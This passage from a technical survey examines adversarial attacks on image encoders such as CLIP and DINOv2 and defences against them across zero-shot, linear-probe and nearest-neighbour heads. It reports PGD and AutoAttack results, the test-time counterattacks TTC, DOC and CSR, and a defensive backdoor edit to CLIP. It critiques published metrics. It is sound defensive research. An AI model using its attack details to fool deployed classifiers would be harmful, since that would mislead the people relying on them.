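No one seems to have published a replication of the three-head comparison in 2025 or 2026. In the closest follow-up, Pulfer and colleagues tested linear heads on DINOv2, zero-shot classification on CLIP, and image retrieval, but did not test a kNN classifier or confidence scores.

*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) counts DINOv2, DINOv3 and PE-Core, Meta's Perception Encoder, among the most powerful visual foundation models, but only DINOv2 existed when Inkawhich and colleagues ran their tests. *DINOv3* reports that its largest model, with about seven billion parameters, reaches 88.4% on ImageNet with a linear probe and withstands image corruptions such as noise and blur better than the encoders in its comparison. Robustness to corruptions is little evidence of robustness to attacks, since the CLIP encoders of 2023 also withstood random noise but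 failed against computed perturbations of the same nominal strength.

Some newer encoders would make the missing comparison easy to run. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) evaluates the same class token on ImageNet both with text prompts and with a vote among the ten nearest training images. Adding a linear probe and testing all three classifiers on the same set of attacked images would provide the comparison for a single encoder on a task with 1,000 classes.

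## Zero-shot classification under attack

A zero-shot head is not trained on the task's images. CLIP's training and the user's wording determine its prompt features, which do not change even if many of the task's images lie close to a boundary. Training a linear probe, by contrast, moves the boundaries to fit labelled images.

PCAM, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, shows how badly prompts can fit a task. The classifier only has to decide whether an image contains a tumour, yet Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, measured 52.95% accuracy for CLIP on the clean images, little better than guessing. After a head attack at 4/255, accuracy fell to 0.00%, so every image that CLIP had labelled correctly was evidently close to the decision boundary.

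### Narrow cosines and a large scale factor

CLIP's features for an image and a matching caption are far from parallel. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who built the caption-scoring method *CLIPScore* on CLIP, never saw a negative cosine between an image and a text, and their values generally lay between about 0 and 0.4. Even a cosine of 0.4 is an angle of 66°. CLIP's training does little to bring matching pairs closer than this because the loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to every cosine in a batch would leave it unchanged.

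CLIP multiplies every cosine by a scale factor s before applying the softmax, which turns these small differences into confident probabilities. The model learns s during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and the released models use about 100. The image in the MCM example had a cosine of 0.30 with one of 37 prompts and 0.20 with the others. A scale of 100 raises the winning class's probability from 3.0% to 99.8%.

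The safe radius depends on the top class's lead over the runner-up relative to the distance between their prompt embeddings, and scaling every score equally does not move the decision boundaries. So neither the narrow range of scores nor the scale factor makes the label fragile by itself.

The scale does affect how an attack proceeds. With u for the image feature scaled to length one, pⱼ for the prompt features and qⱼ for the class probabilities, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

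∇L(u) = s (Σⱼ qⱼpⱼ − p_y)

The attack therefore pushes the feature away from the correct prompt p_y and towards a weighted average of all the prompts. When the scale s is large, the attack concentrates on the nearest incorrect prompt. For example, if two incorrect prompts have cosines of 0.25 and 0.20, the closer one gets about 148 times as much weight at s = 100, but only 1.05 times as much at s = 1.

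### How class names and wording change the margin

The zero-shot safe radius is a minimum over all rival classes, so adding a class can shrink it but cannot enlarge it unless the new class becomes the predicted class.

In an invented example, a photograph of a Siamese cat has a cosine of 0.27 with the prompt for "cat" and 0.17 with the prompt for "truck". If the two prompts have a cosine of 0.75 with each other, an attack must turn the image feature by at least 8.1° to change the label. If the user adds "lynx", whose prompt has a cosine of 0.25 with the image and 0.9 with "cat", this angle falls to 2.6°, although the image feature is unchanged. Changing "cat" to "Siamese cat" could raise it again, to 5.2° if the new prompt has a cosine of 0.30 with the image and 0.85 with "lynx".

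Changing only the prompt features can lower zero-shot accuracy on both clean and attacked images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) retrained CLIP's text encoder to tolerate typing errors but kept the image encoder fixed, so the clean image features did not change. With the gentlest version of the training, ImageNet accuracy was 74.7% on clean images and 46.7% under PGD at 2/255. With the most aggressive version, it was 53.3% and 30.5%.

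The aggressive training probably pulled the prompts of different classes together, because it taught the encoder to ignore any change of up to two characters, including changes that produce another word, such as "bear" to "beer". When the researchers ruled out edits that create new English words, the same training left clean accuracy at 70.5%.

Accuracy under attack also depends on the images, not just the class list. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy under an attack at 1/255 was 0.74% on CIFAR-10 but 11.0% on STL10. The two datasets share nine of their ten classes, so the prompts are nearly identical and most of the difference must come from the images, which are only 32 pixels wide in CIFAR-10 and 96 in STL10.

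### Head attacks on undefended CLIP

An attacker who knows the class names can rebuild a zero-shot head without the victim's training data or weights by running the names through the public text encoder.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the gap between class scores instead of the probabilities. AutoAttack combines several attacks and adjusts its step size automatically. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used its first two components.

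| Test | Attack and budget | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, 16 datasets | PGD, 10 rounds, 1/255 | 61.51 | 2.70 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 16 datasets | PGD, 10 rounds, 4/255 | 61.51 | 0.06 |
| Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 15 datasets | PGD, 100 rounds, 1/255 | 64.77 | 5.14 |
| Same | CW, 1/255 | 64.77 | 2.45 |
| Same | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 64.77 | 0.09 |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 13 datasets, ViT-L/14 | AutoAttack components, 2/255 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
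| Same, ViT-H/14 | AutoAttack components, 2/255 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Same, ViT-g/14 | AutoAttack components, 2/255 | 76.9 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues measured 85.08% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. A perturbation budget of 1/255 is enough to make CLIP fail almost completely. Larger encoders are more accurate on clean images but no more robust.

The 15-dataset figures come from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025), which took the results for undefended CLIP from an earlier paper. They show that a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. On STL10, accuracy was 26.11% after 100 rounds of PGD and 0.03% after AutoAttack. The PGD step was probably too large. Each step was as big as the whole perturbation budget, which is too coarse for extra rounds to refine the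 perturbation.

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attacker's objective makes little difference. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, tested three attacks on undefended CLIP: lowering the image's cosine similarity with the correct prompt, steering the image towards a chosen wrong class, and moving the image's feature without using any prompt. Each reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1% or less.

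### TTC: attacking the image a second time

A test-time defence alters the received image just before classification. Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack (TTC) does this with the Euclidean feature attack. The defender doesn't know the correct label, but if the image has been attacked, its feature is in the wrong place, so moving it may help.

Clean images don't need this treatment, so TTC first tries to recognise them. Xing and colleagues found that small random noise moves the features of attacked images less than those of clean images, which they call "false stability". TTC works as follows:

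1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 and compute τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, run PGD for two rounds to maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with δ limited to 4/255.
4. Average the perturbations from all the rounds, giving about 87% of the weight to the last one, and classify the result.

Against PGD at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy on the 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17%. Random noise of the same strength raised it to only 3.86%, so the direction of the counterattack matters. Clean accuracy fell by 1.76 points on average, but by 10.3 points on ImageNet, where random noise lowered it by only 0.35 points. The threshold evidently misclassified many clean ImageNet photographs as attacked.

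TTC uses only image features and returns an ordinary image, so any head could classify it. In its main tests, the attacker has CLIP's weights but does not know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have beaten earlier test-time defences by designing attacks specifically for them, and they discuss possible attacks of this kind on TTC.

### DOC: a more varied counterattack

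Jiang and colleagues argue that TTC searches too narrowly, because moving away from the current feature is not the same as undoing the attack. Their Directional Orthogonal Counterattack (DOC) adds a random direction to each step. If g is the gradient scaled to length one and r is a random vector, DOC removes the part of r that lies along g, rescales the remainder to length one as r⊥, and computes

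d = g + λr⊥
mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)d

It then moves each pixel value according to the sign of mₜ, a running average that gives the counterattack momentum.

DOC also replaces TTC's single noise test with the average cosine similarity between the image's feature and the features of several noisy copies. This average sets a smooth weight that blends the counterattack with plain noise. The paper's text describes unstable features as the sign of an attack, but its formula applies the strongest counterattack to images with stable features, which agrees with TTC's "false stability".

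On CIFAR-10 under PGD at 4/255, DOC reached 38.14% accuracy, compared with 30.25% for TTC and 0.00% without a defence. DOC's clean accuracy was 81.25%, almost the same as TTC's. The random direction and momentum account for most of its gain over TTC. Across the 16 datasets, adding them to TTC raised accuracy under attack from 21.43% to 31.83%, while adding only the new noise test raised it to 23.37%.

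Like TTC, DOC needs no prompts and could be used with another classification head. Its main experiments test it against PGD, CW and AutoAttack, but not against an attack designed to defeat this defence. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends counterattacks by using several views of the image to guide them.

### CSR: using a blurred copy as a guide

TTC and DOC push a feature away from its current position without a target to move it towards. Nie and colleagues use a blurred copy of the image as the target. They found that blurring hardly changes the features of clean images but sharply changes those of attacked images, because CLIP is most sensitive to changes in fine detail and attacks exploit this. For each of the four CLIP encoders they measured, about 90% of the attack gradient's energy lay in the middle and high frequencies.

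Their method, Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), has four steps:

1. Blur the image to obtain x_low.
2. If cos(f(x), f(x_low)) is at least 0.85, classify the original image unchanged.
3. Otherwise, run PGD for three rounds within 4/255 to maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(x_low)) − λ cos(f(x + δ), f(x)).
4. Keep the version with the highest value of this objective and classify it.

Classifying the blurred image works less well than CSR, because blurring also removes details that distinguish similar classes. On ImageNet at 1/255, blurring alone gave 30.5% accuracy and CSR gave 58.9%.

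CSR does not use the class prompts, and Nie and colleagues tested it beyond classification. In CLIP-based segmentation, it raised the score under attack from 20.8 to 37.5, close to the clean score of 37.7. It also raised the captioning accuracy under attack of LLaVA, a language model that takes CLIP's image features as input, from 21.3% to 64.3%. TTC reached only 21.9 in segmentation and 24.1% in captioning.

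Nie and colleagues do not report an attack that takes CSR into account, but they tested an attack that violates its assumption. It changes the colours of the whole image, and blurring does not remove this change. Under this attack, CSR's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.7%.

### BaP: a backdoor that detects attacks

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a network that makes a particular trigger produce a particular response. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, plant one to detect adversarial images. Their method, BaP, edits one layer of CLIP's image encoder:

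1. Record the layer's activations for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and for attacked versions of them, and average the differences.
2. Keep the part of this average shift that lies in directions where clean activations are weak. This gives the trigger direction t.
3. Choose an output direction y from the text feature of an arbitrary prompt, such as "a white teapot", again keeping only directions that clean images hardly use.
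4. Replace the layer's weight matrix W with W + ytᵀ/‖t‖².

An activation h now adds y(t·h)/‖t‖² to the layer's output. Attacked images tend to have a large t·h, so they produce a strong response along y, while clean images produce almost none. If the response exceeds a threshold, BaP moves the image's feature away from its current position for two rounds, as TTC does, and then takes one step towards the activations typical of clean images. Without the first two rounds, average accuracy at 1/255 was 22.3% instead of 52.3%.

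BaP uses one arbitrary prompt but no class prompts, so the class list can change freely. It is slightly harder to use with another head than TTC or CSR, because it changes the encoder. A user would have to check that a linear probe or stored features made with the original encoder still work. In captioning with LLaVA, BaP helped little, raising the score under one attack from 21.1 to 24.6.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and maximises the edited model's classification error while keeping the response along y below the threshold. On ImageNet at 1/255, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. The attack does not target the correction that follows detection, so one that also did so might lower accuracy further.

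### Comparing the defences

The table adds three defences that do use the class prompts. Anti-Adversary moves the image towards its most similar prompt, Hedge Defense raises the loss for all classes at once, and R-TPT adjusts the prompts separately for every test image. To protect a linear probe or kNN head, each would have to be redesigned to use that head's scores.

The figures are percentage accuracy under attack. The PGD columns show averages over 16 datasets, and the AutoAttack column covers the six general object datasets among them. The second column comes from Jiang and colleagues, and the last two come from Nie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who used CLIP ViT-B/16.

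| Defence | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Anti-Adversary | 0.53 | 34.4 | 2.7 |
| Hedge Defense | 1.38 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| R-TPT | – | 51.2 | 28.4 |
| TTC | 21.22 | 24.5 | 0.6 |
| DOC | 31.02 | – | – |
| CSR | – | 58.1 | 66.4 |
| BaP | – | 52.3 | 35.3 |

The averages in the two PGD columns include PCAM, where guessing scores about 50%. DOC's 52.95% on PCAM accounts for 3.3 points of its 31.02% average, even though that score is near chance and equals CLIP's accuracy on the clean images.

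Results for TTC also conflict. Jiang and colleagues measured about 22% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, averaged over all 16 datasets, while Nie and colleagues measured at most 0.6% in any of their four groups of datasets. The two teams probably used different encoders, since CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 59.72% in one paper and 63.9% in the other. They may also have used different numbers of counterattack rounds. Xing and colleagues used five rounds instead of two at this budget, but Nie and colleagues report only that they kept each method's original settings. The TTC results in *Backdoor as Probe* don't resolve the conflict, because they are identical to those of Nie and colleagues and the two papers share several authors.

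The attack used to test CSR on images of scenes was clearly not the strongest possible. Under 50 rounds of PGD at 4/255, CSR classified the attacked images with 43.8% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for clean ones. An attacker who knew the defence could always submit the clean image, since a perturbation of zero is within the budget, so the strongest attack cannot leave accuracy above 39.8%.

The attack may reveal the correct label to the defence. It uses that label to push the image away from the correct prompt, so a defence that reverses the push moves the image towards that prompt, perhaps closer than it was originally. Nie and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and their ImageNet results at 4/255 fit it. CSR kept 60.3% accuracy when PGD lowered the cosine similarity with the correct prompt, but 49.7% when PGD attacked the feature without a label.

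### What a robust text encoder adds

Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LEAF to make CLIP's text encoder robust to small spelling changes. In each training step, LEAF tries a blank at 50 random positions in a sentence and picks the position that moves the text feature furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. Training minimises ‖g(S) − g_new(S′)‖², which keeps the new encoder g_new's feature for the altered sentence S′ close to the original encoder g's feature for the correct sentence S.

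To test text robustness, they reversed the usual zero-shot set-up. CLIP assigned news articles to four topics by comparing each article's text feature with the features of four pictures, one per topic. The attacker could change one character of the article. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP ViT-L/14. The robust image encoder was hardened against attack with Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE method.

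| Robust image encoder | Robust text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | News, clean | News, one character changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Yes | No | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| No | Yes | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

A robust text encoder alone does not protect against attacks on images, because the image feature moves just as far with it as without it. In ordinary zero-shot classification, the user writes the prompts, so the attacker cannot misspell them. LEAF is more useful where outsiders supply the text, as in image search. When two characters of each query were changed, the original ViT-L/14 model ranked the right image first for 30.66% of queries, and the model with robust image and text encoders did so for 40.22%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did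 not test an attacker who alters the image and the text together.

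## Linear probes under attack

Unlike a zero-shot head, a linear probe can fit its boundaries to the task's own images. But ordinary training uses only clean features, so the probe learns to use any direction in feature space that helps predict the label, including directions along which an attacker can easily shift the features.

### What training on clean features rewards

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) explains the problem with a model that has one strong signal and many weak ones. Suppose a feature has 101 entries and the label y is +1 or −1. The first entry equals y for 90% of images and −y for the rest. Each of the other 100 entries equals 0.3y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches y for only 62% of images. The average of these 100 entries has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign matches y for 99.9% of images.

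Training on clean features therefore favours the average. But if an attacker can shift every entry by 0.6, the average moves to about −0.3y and is right for only 0.1% of images. The same shift can't change the sign of the first entry, so a probe that used only that entry would keep its 90% accuracy. The paper found a similar trade-off in linear classifiers trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. Beyond a certain point, adding further weakly predictive inputs raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

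A linear probe also cannot ignore small changes, because its score adds them all up. *Feature Purification* (2020) points out that a network with ReLU units can discard weak signals, since these units output zero until their input passes a threshold.

These arguments show what can go wrong, but the damage to a real probe depends on which directions in feature space the attacker can reach through the encoder.

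### Eight encoders and 34 attacks

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) reports the broadest measurements. It compares seven encoders trained without labels (Barlow Twins, BYOL, DINO, MoCoV3, SimCLR, SwAV and VICReg) with one trained on labels. All seven methods train the encoder to give similar features to different views of the same photograph. The encoders in the main comparison are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and are much smaller than current foundation models.

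The tests covered linear classifiers on ImageNet and on nine other datasets, including aircraft, cars, flowers, food, pets and textures. For these nine, a linear probe was trained on each frozen encoder, and the tests were then repeated after fine-tuning the whole network.

Eighteen of the attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, and 16 use one universal perturbation for the whole dataset. The table gives the percentage of clean accuracy lost, averaged over the attacks. A drop from 80% to 40% accuracy counts as 50%.

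| Encoder | ImageNet, all attacks | Nine datasets, linear probe, all attacks | Same, per-image attacks | Nine datasets, fine-tuned, per-image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 46 | 51 | 56 | 45 |
| Barlow Twins | 49 | 54 | 58 | 50 |
| VICReg | 48 | 54 | 57 | 50 |
| BYOL | 48 | 55 | 59 | 47 |
| DINO | 55 | 57 | 62 | 50 |
| SimCLR | 53 | 57 | 62 | 51 |
| SwAV | 57 | 60 | 63 | 49 |
| Supervised | 55 | 60 | 63 | 47 |

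With linear probes, the average drop in accuracy ranged from 51% for MoCoV3 to 60% for SwAV and the supervised encoder. The drop varied much more across datasets than across encoders. On MoCoV3, average accuracy fell from 92.9% to 66.1% on the object photographs of Caltech-101, but from 80.2% to 17.9% on CIFAR-100.

The averages also obscure the near-total success of the strongest attacks. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy list the result of every attack in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. On ImageNet, changing a single pixel left accuracy between 66% and 73%, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed pixel budget, left every encoder with at most 0.2%. The average drop of 51% therefore depends on the mix of weak and strong attacks.

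The budgets for the main PGD tests are 0.25 and 1, almost certainly in 255ths, though the paper doesn't state the unit. PGD left between 26% and 42% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 0.25, and no more than 1.5% at a budget of 1. The encoders therefore differ mainly in how they withstand extremely small perturbations, which at 0.25 would be lost to rounding if the image were saved as an ordinary 8-bit file.

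DINOv2 followed the same pattern. PGD at 0.25 lowered the ImageNet accuracy of its ViT-B version from 84.4% to 48.5%, and PGD at 1 lowered it to 0.8%. Çağatan and colleagues caution against comparing DINOv2 directly with the other encoders because it was trained on over 100 times as many images.

Pre-training clearly affected robustness among the smaller encoders. Successive versions of MoCo lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their ImageNet accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to extra layers used during pre-training, although batch size and image augmentation also changed. Architecture had no consistent effect. Replacing the ResNet with a vision transformer of similar size reduced DINO's drop from 55% to 46% but raised MoCoV3's from 46% to 61%.

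Probes on frozen diffusion models, which are trained to generate images by removing noise, appear to need protection against attack, despite early results suggesting otherwise. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reported substantial robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for heads trained on these models' features. However, the classifier adds random noise to its input, which can weaken an attack that computes its gradient from one noise sample. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) retested one of the non-linear heads with an attack that averages over the noise and found 17.3% robust accuracy, compared with the reported 46.0%. A linear probe on another diffusion encoder, tested with the noise fixed, was also much less robust than classifiers trained to resist attack.

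### Frozen encoders and fine-tuned encoders

The encoders that lost most on ImageNet also tended to lose most on the other datasets. Over all attacks, Çağatan and colleagues found a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.93 between the ImageNet drop and the linear-probe drop, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. This would be expected if much of the vulnerability comes from the frozen encoder, since each new task changes the head and the images but not the encoder.

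For per-image attacks alone, the correlation fell from 0.79 with linear probes to 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, it was 0.83 with linear probes and 0.88 after fine-tuning. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes an encoder's weakness to per-image attacks but leaves its weakness to universal ones largely unchanged.

The correlation of 0.12 is fragile because all eight per-image drops after fine-tuning lie between 45% and 51%, so tiny differences decide the ranking. Recalculating it from the published per-image drops, which are rounded to whole percentages, gives 0.26. The correlation may be low partly because fine-tuning made the encoders too similar to rank.

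Fine-tuned networks had a smaller average per-image drop than probes, 49% compared with 60%. The attacker had the fine-tuned weights in these tests, so the smaller drop isn't just due to attacks computed on the old encoder failing to transfer.

Readers can't fully check the fine-tuning results, because every fine-tuning table repeats the same per-image results, copied by mistake from the linear probes on aircraft. For example, the table for fine-tuned CIFAR-10 lists Barlow Twins at 8.92% accuracy under a one-step attack, while the main paper lists 66.9%. The summary averages don't match the copied rows, so they probably come from the correct data, but readers can't see which attacks fine-tuning helped against.

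In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for fine-tuning. They adapted a ViT-B encoder, pretrained with labels, to five datasets in seven ways. They tested it repeatedly during adaptation, using 15 rounds of PGD at 1/255, and kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both clean and robust accuracy. A larger area under the resulting curve means a better trade-off between the two.

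| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BitFit (bias terms only) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter (small added layers) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The linear probe scored below full fine-tuning on all five datasets, though only slightly on three. Changing a small part of the network usually worked better than either.

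On Caltech-256, robust accuracy for four methods, including full fine-tuning, rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10% with further training, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first learns to use its existing features and later learns fragile ones that predict the new labels. This explanation fits the model of one strong signal and many weak ones, but they did not measure which features the network used.

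Their mathematical argument for why full fine-tuning should be fragile is less convincing. It represents full fine-tuning by adding a second copy of every weight to a linear classifier. The copies double every score, so they can't change any predicted label, but the formula treats them as new features.

All these results are for encoders that were not trained to resist attack. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) started from an encoder that was, and found that the order reversed because a linear probe leaves the robust features intact.

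### Direction Ratio and Magnitude Ratio

Çağatan and colleagues also tried to separate the encoder's part in an error from the head's. They compared how far an attack moves the feature f with how far it moves the vector l of class scores:

D = mean(1 − cos(l, l_adv)) / mean(1 − cos(f, f_adv))

M = mean ‖l − l_adv‖ / mean ‖f − f_adv‖

The Direction Ratio D is large if the scores change direction more than the features do. The Magnitude Ratio M is large if the scores move farther than the features do.

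An invented example shows how the ratios work for a single image. An attack moves the feature from (4, 3) to (3, 4). The cosine between these vectors is 0.96, and the distance is √2. The head has the weight vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 2), so the scores change from (5, 2) to (2, 5) and the label changes from the first class to the second. The cosine between the score vectors is 20/29, or about 0.69, and the distance is √18. This gives

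D = 0.31 / 0.04 ≈ 7.8 and M = √18 / √2 = 3

By this measure, the head has greatly amplified a small change in the feature's direction. Çağatan and colleagues also interpret a high D as instability in the head in their text, but their table caption has the opposite interpretation, labelling values above 1.5 "backbone dominant" (the backbone is the encoder).

Both ratios can change when the classifier's decisions do not. Adding 10 to both biases makes the scores (15, 12) before the attack and (12, 15) after it. All predictions and softmax probabilities stay the same, but D falls from 7.8 to 0.6. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises M from 3 to 30 and leaves every label unchanged. Neither ratio measures the distance to a decision boundary, so we cannot use either to determine whether the encoder or the head caused an error.

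The number of classes matters too. A ResNet-50 feature has 2,048 entries, whereas the score vector has ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. If every score moves by the same amount, the score vector moves ten times as far with 1,000 classes as with ten. The published values of M range from 0.7 to 4.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.0 to 17.4 on ImageNet, and much of that difference may reflect the number of scores. Cosines are also hard to compare between features and scores, because ResNet-50 features contain no negative values and so share a large common part that keeps their cosines high, while score vectors can point in any direction.

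### Whether the ratios explain the drops

Çağatan and colleagues measured D and M under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step the size of the whole budget, here 0.25. They then fitted a plane that predicts each encoder's drop from its two ratios. R², the share of the variation in the drops that the plane accounts for, ranged from 0.56 to 0.85 for linear probes and from 0.05 to 0.52 for fine-tuned networks.

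They cite the range for probes as evidence that D "strongly correlates with vulnerability", but those figures combine both ratios. Fitting each ratio separately to the published values gives a different result.

| Test | D alone | M alone | D and M together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
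| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

D alone explains at most half of the variation in the drops, and on CIFAR-100 the Magnitude Ratio predicts them much better. Çağatan and colleagues illustrate the trend on CIFAR-10 with SwAV, which has a D of 3.1 and lost 79%, and SimCLR, which has a D of 1.5 and lost 58%. Other pairs contradict the trend. For example, BYOL has a D of only 1.6 but lost 67%, more than Barlow Twins, which has a D of 2.7 and lost 64%. On ImageNet, the supervised encoder has the highest D, 1.4, but a below-average drop of 49%.

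Eight encoders are very few for fitting a plane. Even if the ratios were unrelated to the drops, R² would average 2/7, or about 0.29. Under the usual statistical assumptions, chance alone would produce an R² of at least 0.56, the ImageNet value, about 13% of the time, and an R² of at least 0.85, the CIFAR-100 value, less than 1% of the time. The eight points are also not fully distinct, since Barlow Twins and VICReg have the same rounded ratios and the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

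The choice of attack is a bigger problem. On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight probes were more accurate under FGSM at a budget of 1 than at 0.25, with Barlow Twins rising from 33% to 54%. The strongest possible attack can't become weaker as its budget grows, because every smaller perturbation is still allowed, so FGSM's single large step evidently overshot.

With 20 rounds of PGD at the same budget of 0.25, the contrast between SwAV and SimCLR almost disappears, with SwAV losing 78% and SimCLR 74%. A plane fitted to the PGD drops on CIFAR-10, using the published ratios, has an R² of only 0.17, which is lower than unrelated numbers would give on average. Ratios measured under PGD might predict these drops better, but the published ones mainly describe behaviour under FGSM. Çağatan and colleagues acknowledge that their pattern may be specific to that attack.

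Their data don't fully support their explanation of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, SwAV's drop on CIFAR-10 under FGSM shrank from 79% to 17%, although its D was still 1.7, and they infer that fine-tuning helps the head to stabilise its predictions. But fine-tuning changes both the encoder and the head, so the attacked features may have moved less, or the clean features may have ended up further from the boundaries. Attacking a new linear probe trained on the fine-tuned encoder would help to separate the encoder's effect from the head's.

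### Regularisation and the amount of training data

L2 regularisation penalises large weights. This discourages a linear classifier from relying on directions in which clean data barely vary, because such directions need large weights to affect the score. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) measured this on linear image classifiers without a deep encoder. As the penalty weakened by a factor of 100,000, the weights shifted towards low-variance directions and smaller changes to the image were enough to cross the boundary. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) explains that a classifier with a strong penalty misclassifies some training images in order to keep its boundary away from the rest.

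The evidence for probes on deep encoders is weaker. Nern and colleagues found that a weight penalty reduced the rise in loss under attack, but smaller weights can reduce that rise without moving any decision boundary. A useful test would compare robust accuracy, or the safe radius, across penalties on the same frozen encoder.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) changes the features instead of the head. It replaces the encoder with a matrix U that computes z = Uᵀx, so a score w·z equals (Uw)·x. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can then lower the score by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute values in Uw, if no pixel reaches the limit of its range. Making U sparse, so that each feature depends on few pixels, tends to reduce this sum. In the paper's tests, sparse features withstood attacks better than ordinary ones,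 and clean accuracy stayed competitive. The formula doesn't apply to a deep encoder, because its response to a pixel changes from image to image.

The number of labelled images could affect a probe's robustness because some feature directions correlate with the labels only by chance. A direction of pure noise typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with a two-class label when there are 100 images, and about 0.01 when there are 10,000. A probe trained on few images may therefore give weight to more directions that are useless on new images but that an attacker can still use. Comparing the nine datasets of Çağatan and colleagues can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in their classes and kinds of image. Training probes on subsets of different sizes from one dataset, with the encoder fixed, would isolate it.

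## Nearest-neighbour classification under attack

A kNN head has no weights to train, so it can't learn to rely on fragile directions the way a linear probe can. It labels an image by a vote among the k stored images with the closest features. A slight change to the image's feature usually leaves the vote unchanged, so the gradient of the vote is zero, and it is undefined where the vote changes. Running PGD on the vote itself therefore gives an attacker no direction to follow.

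For a few years these properties made kNN look like a defence. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) reports a geometric argument for this. Each stored image has a region of points closer to it than to any other stored image. These regions extend far in directions in which real images don't vary, and many researchers believed that adversarial perturbations lie along exactly those directions.

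An experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seemed to support this. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), a network trained to resist attack fell to 0% accuracy under perturbations of up to half the pixel range, while kNN on the raw pixels classified 78% of the same images correctly. An attack aimed at kNN itself produced digits that began to look like the wrong class.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

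Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing photographs, so later defences applied kNN to the features inside a neural network. The best known is DkNN, which Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built from the outputs of every layer:

1. Run the new image through the network and record each layer's output.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training images with the most similar outputs.
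3. For each class, count how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a different label.
4. Choose the class with the fewest dissenting neighbours.

DkNN also computes a confidence value called credibility, which is the share of held-out images with at least as many dissenting neighbours as the test image. If 12 of a test image's 300 neighbours across four layers dissent, and 600 of 750 held-out images have 12 or more dissenting neighbours, the credibility is 0.8.

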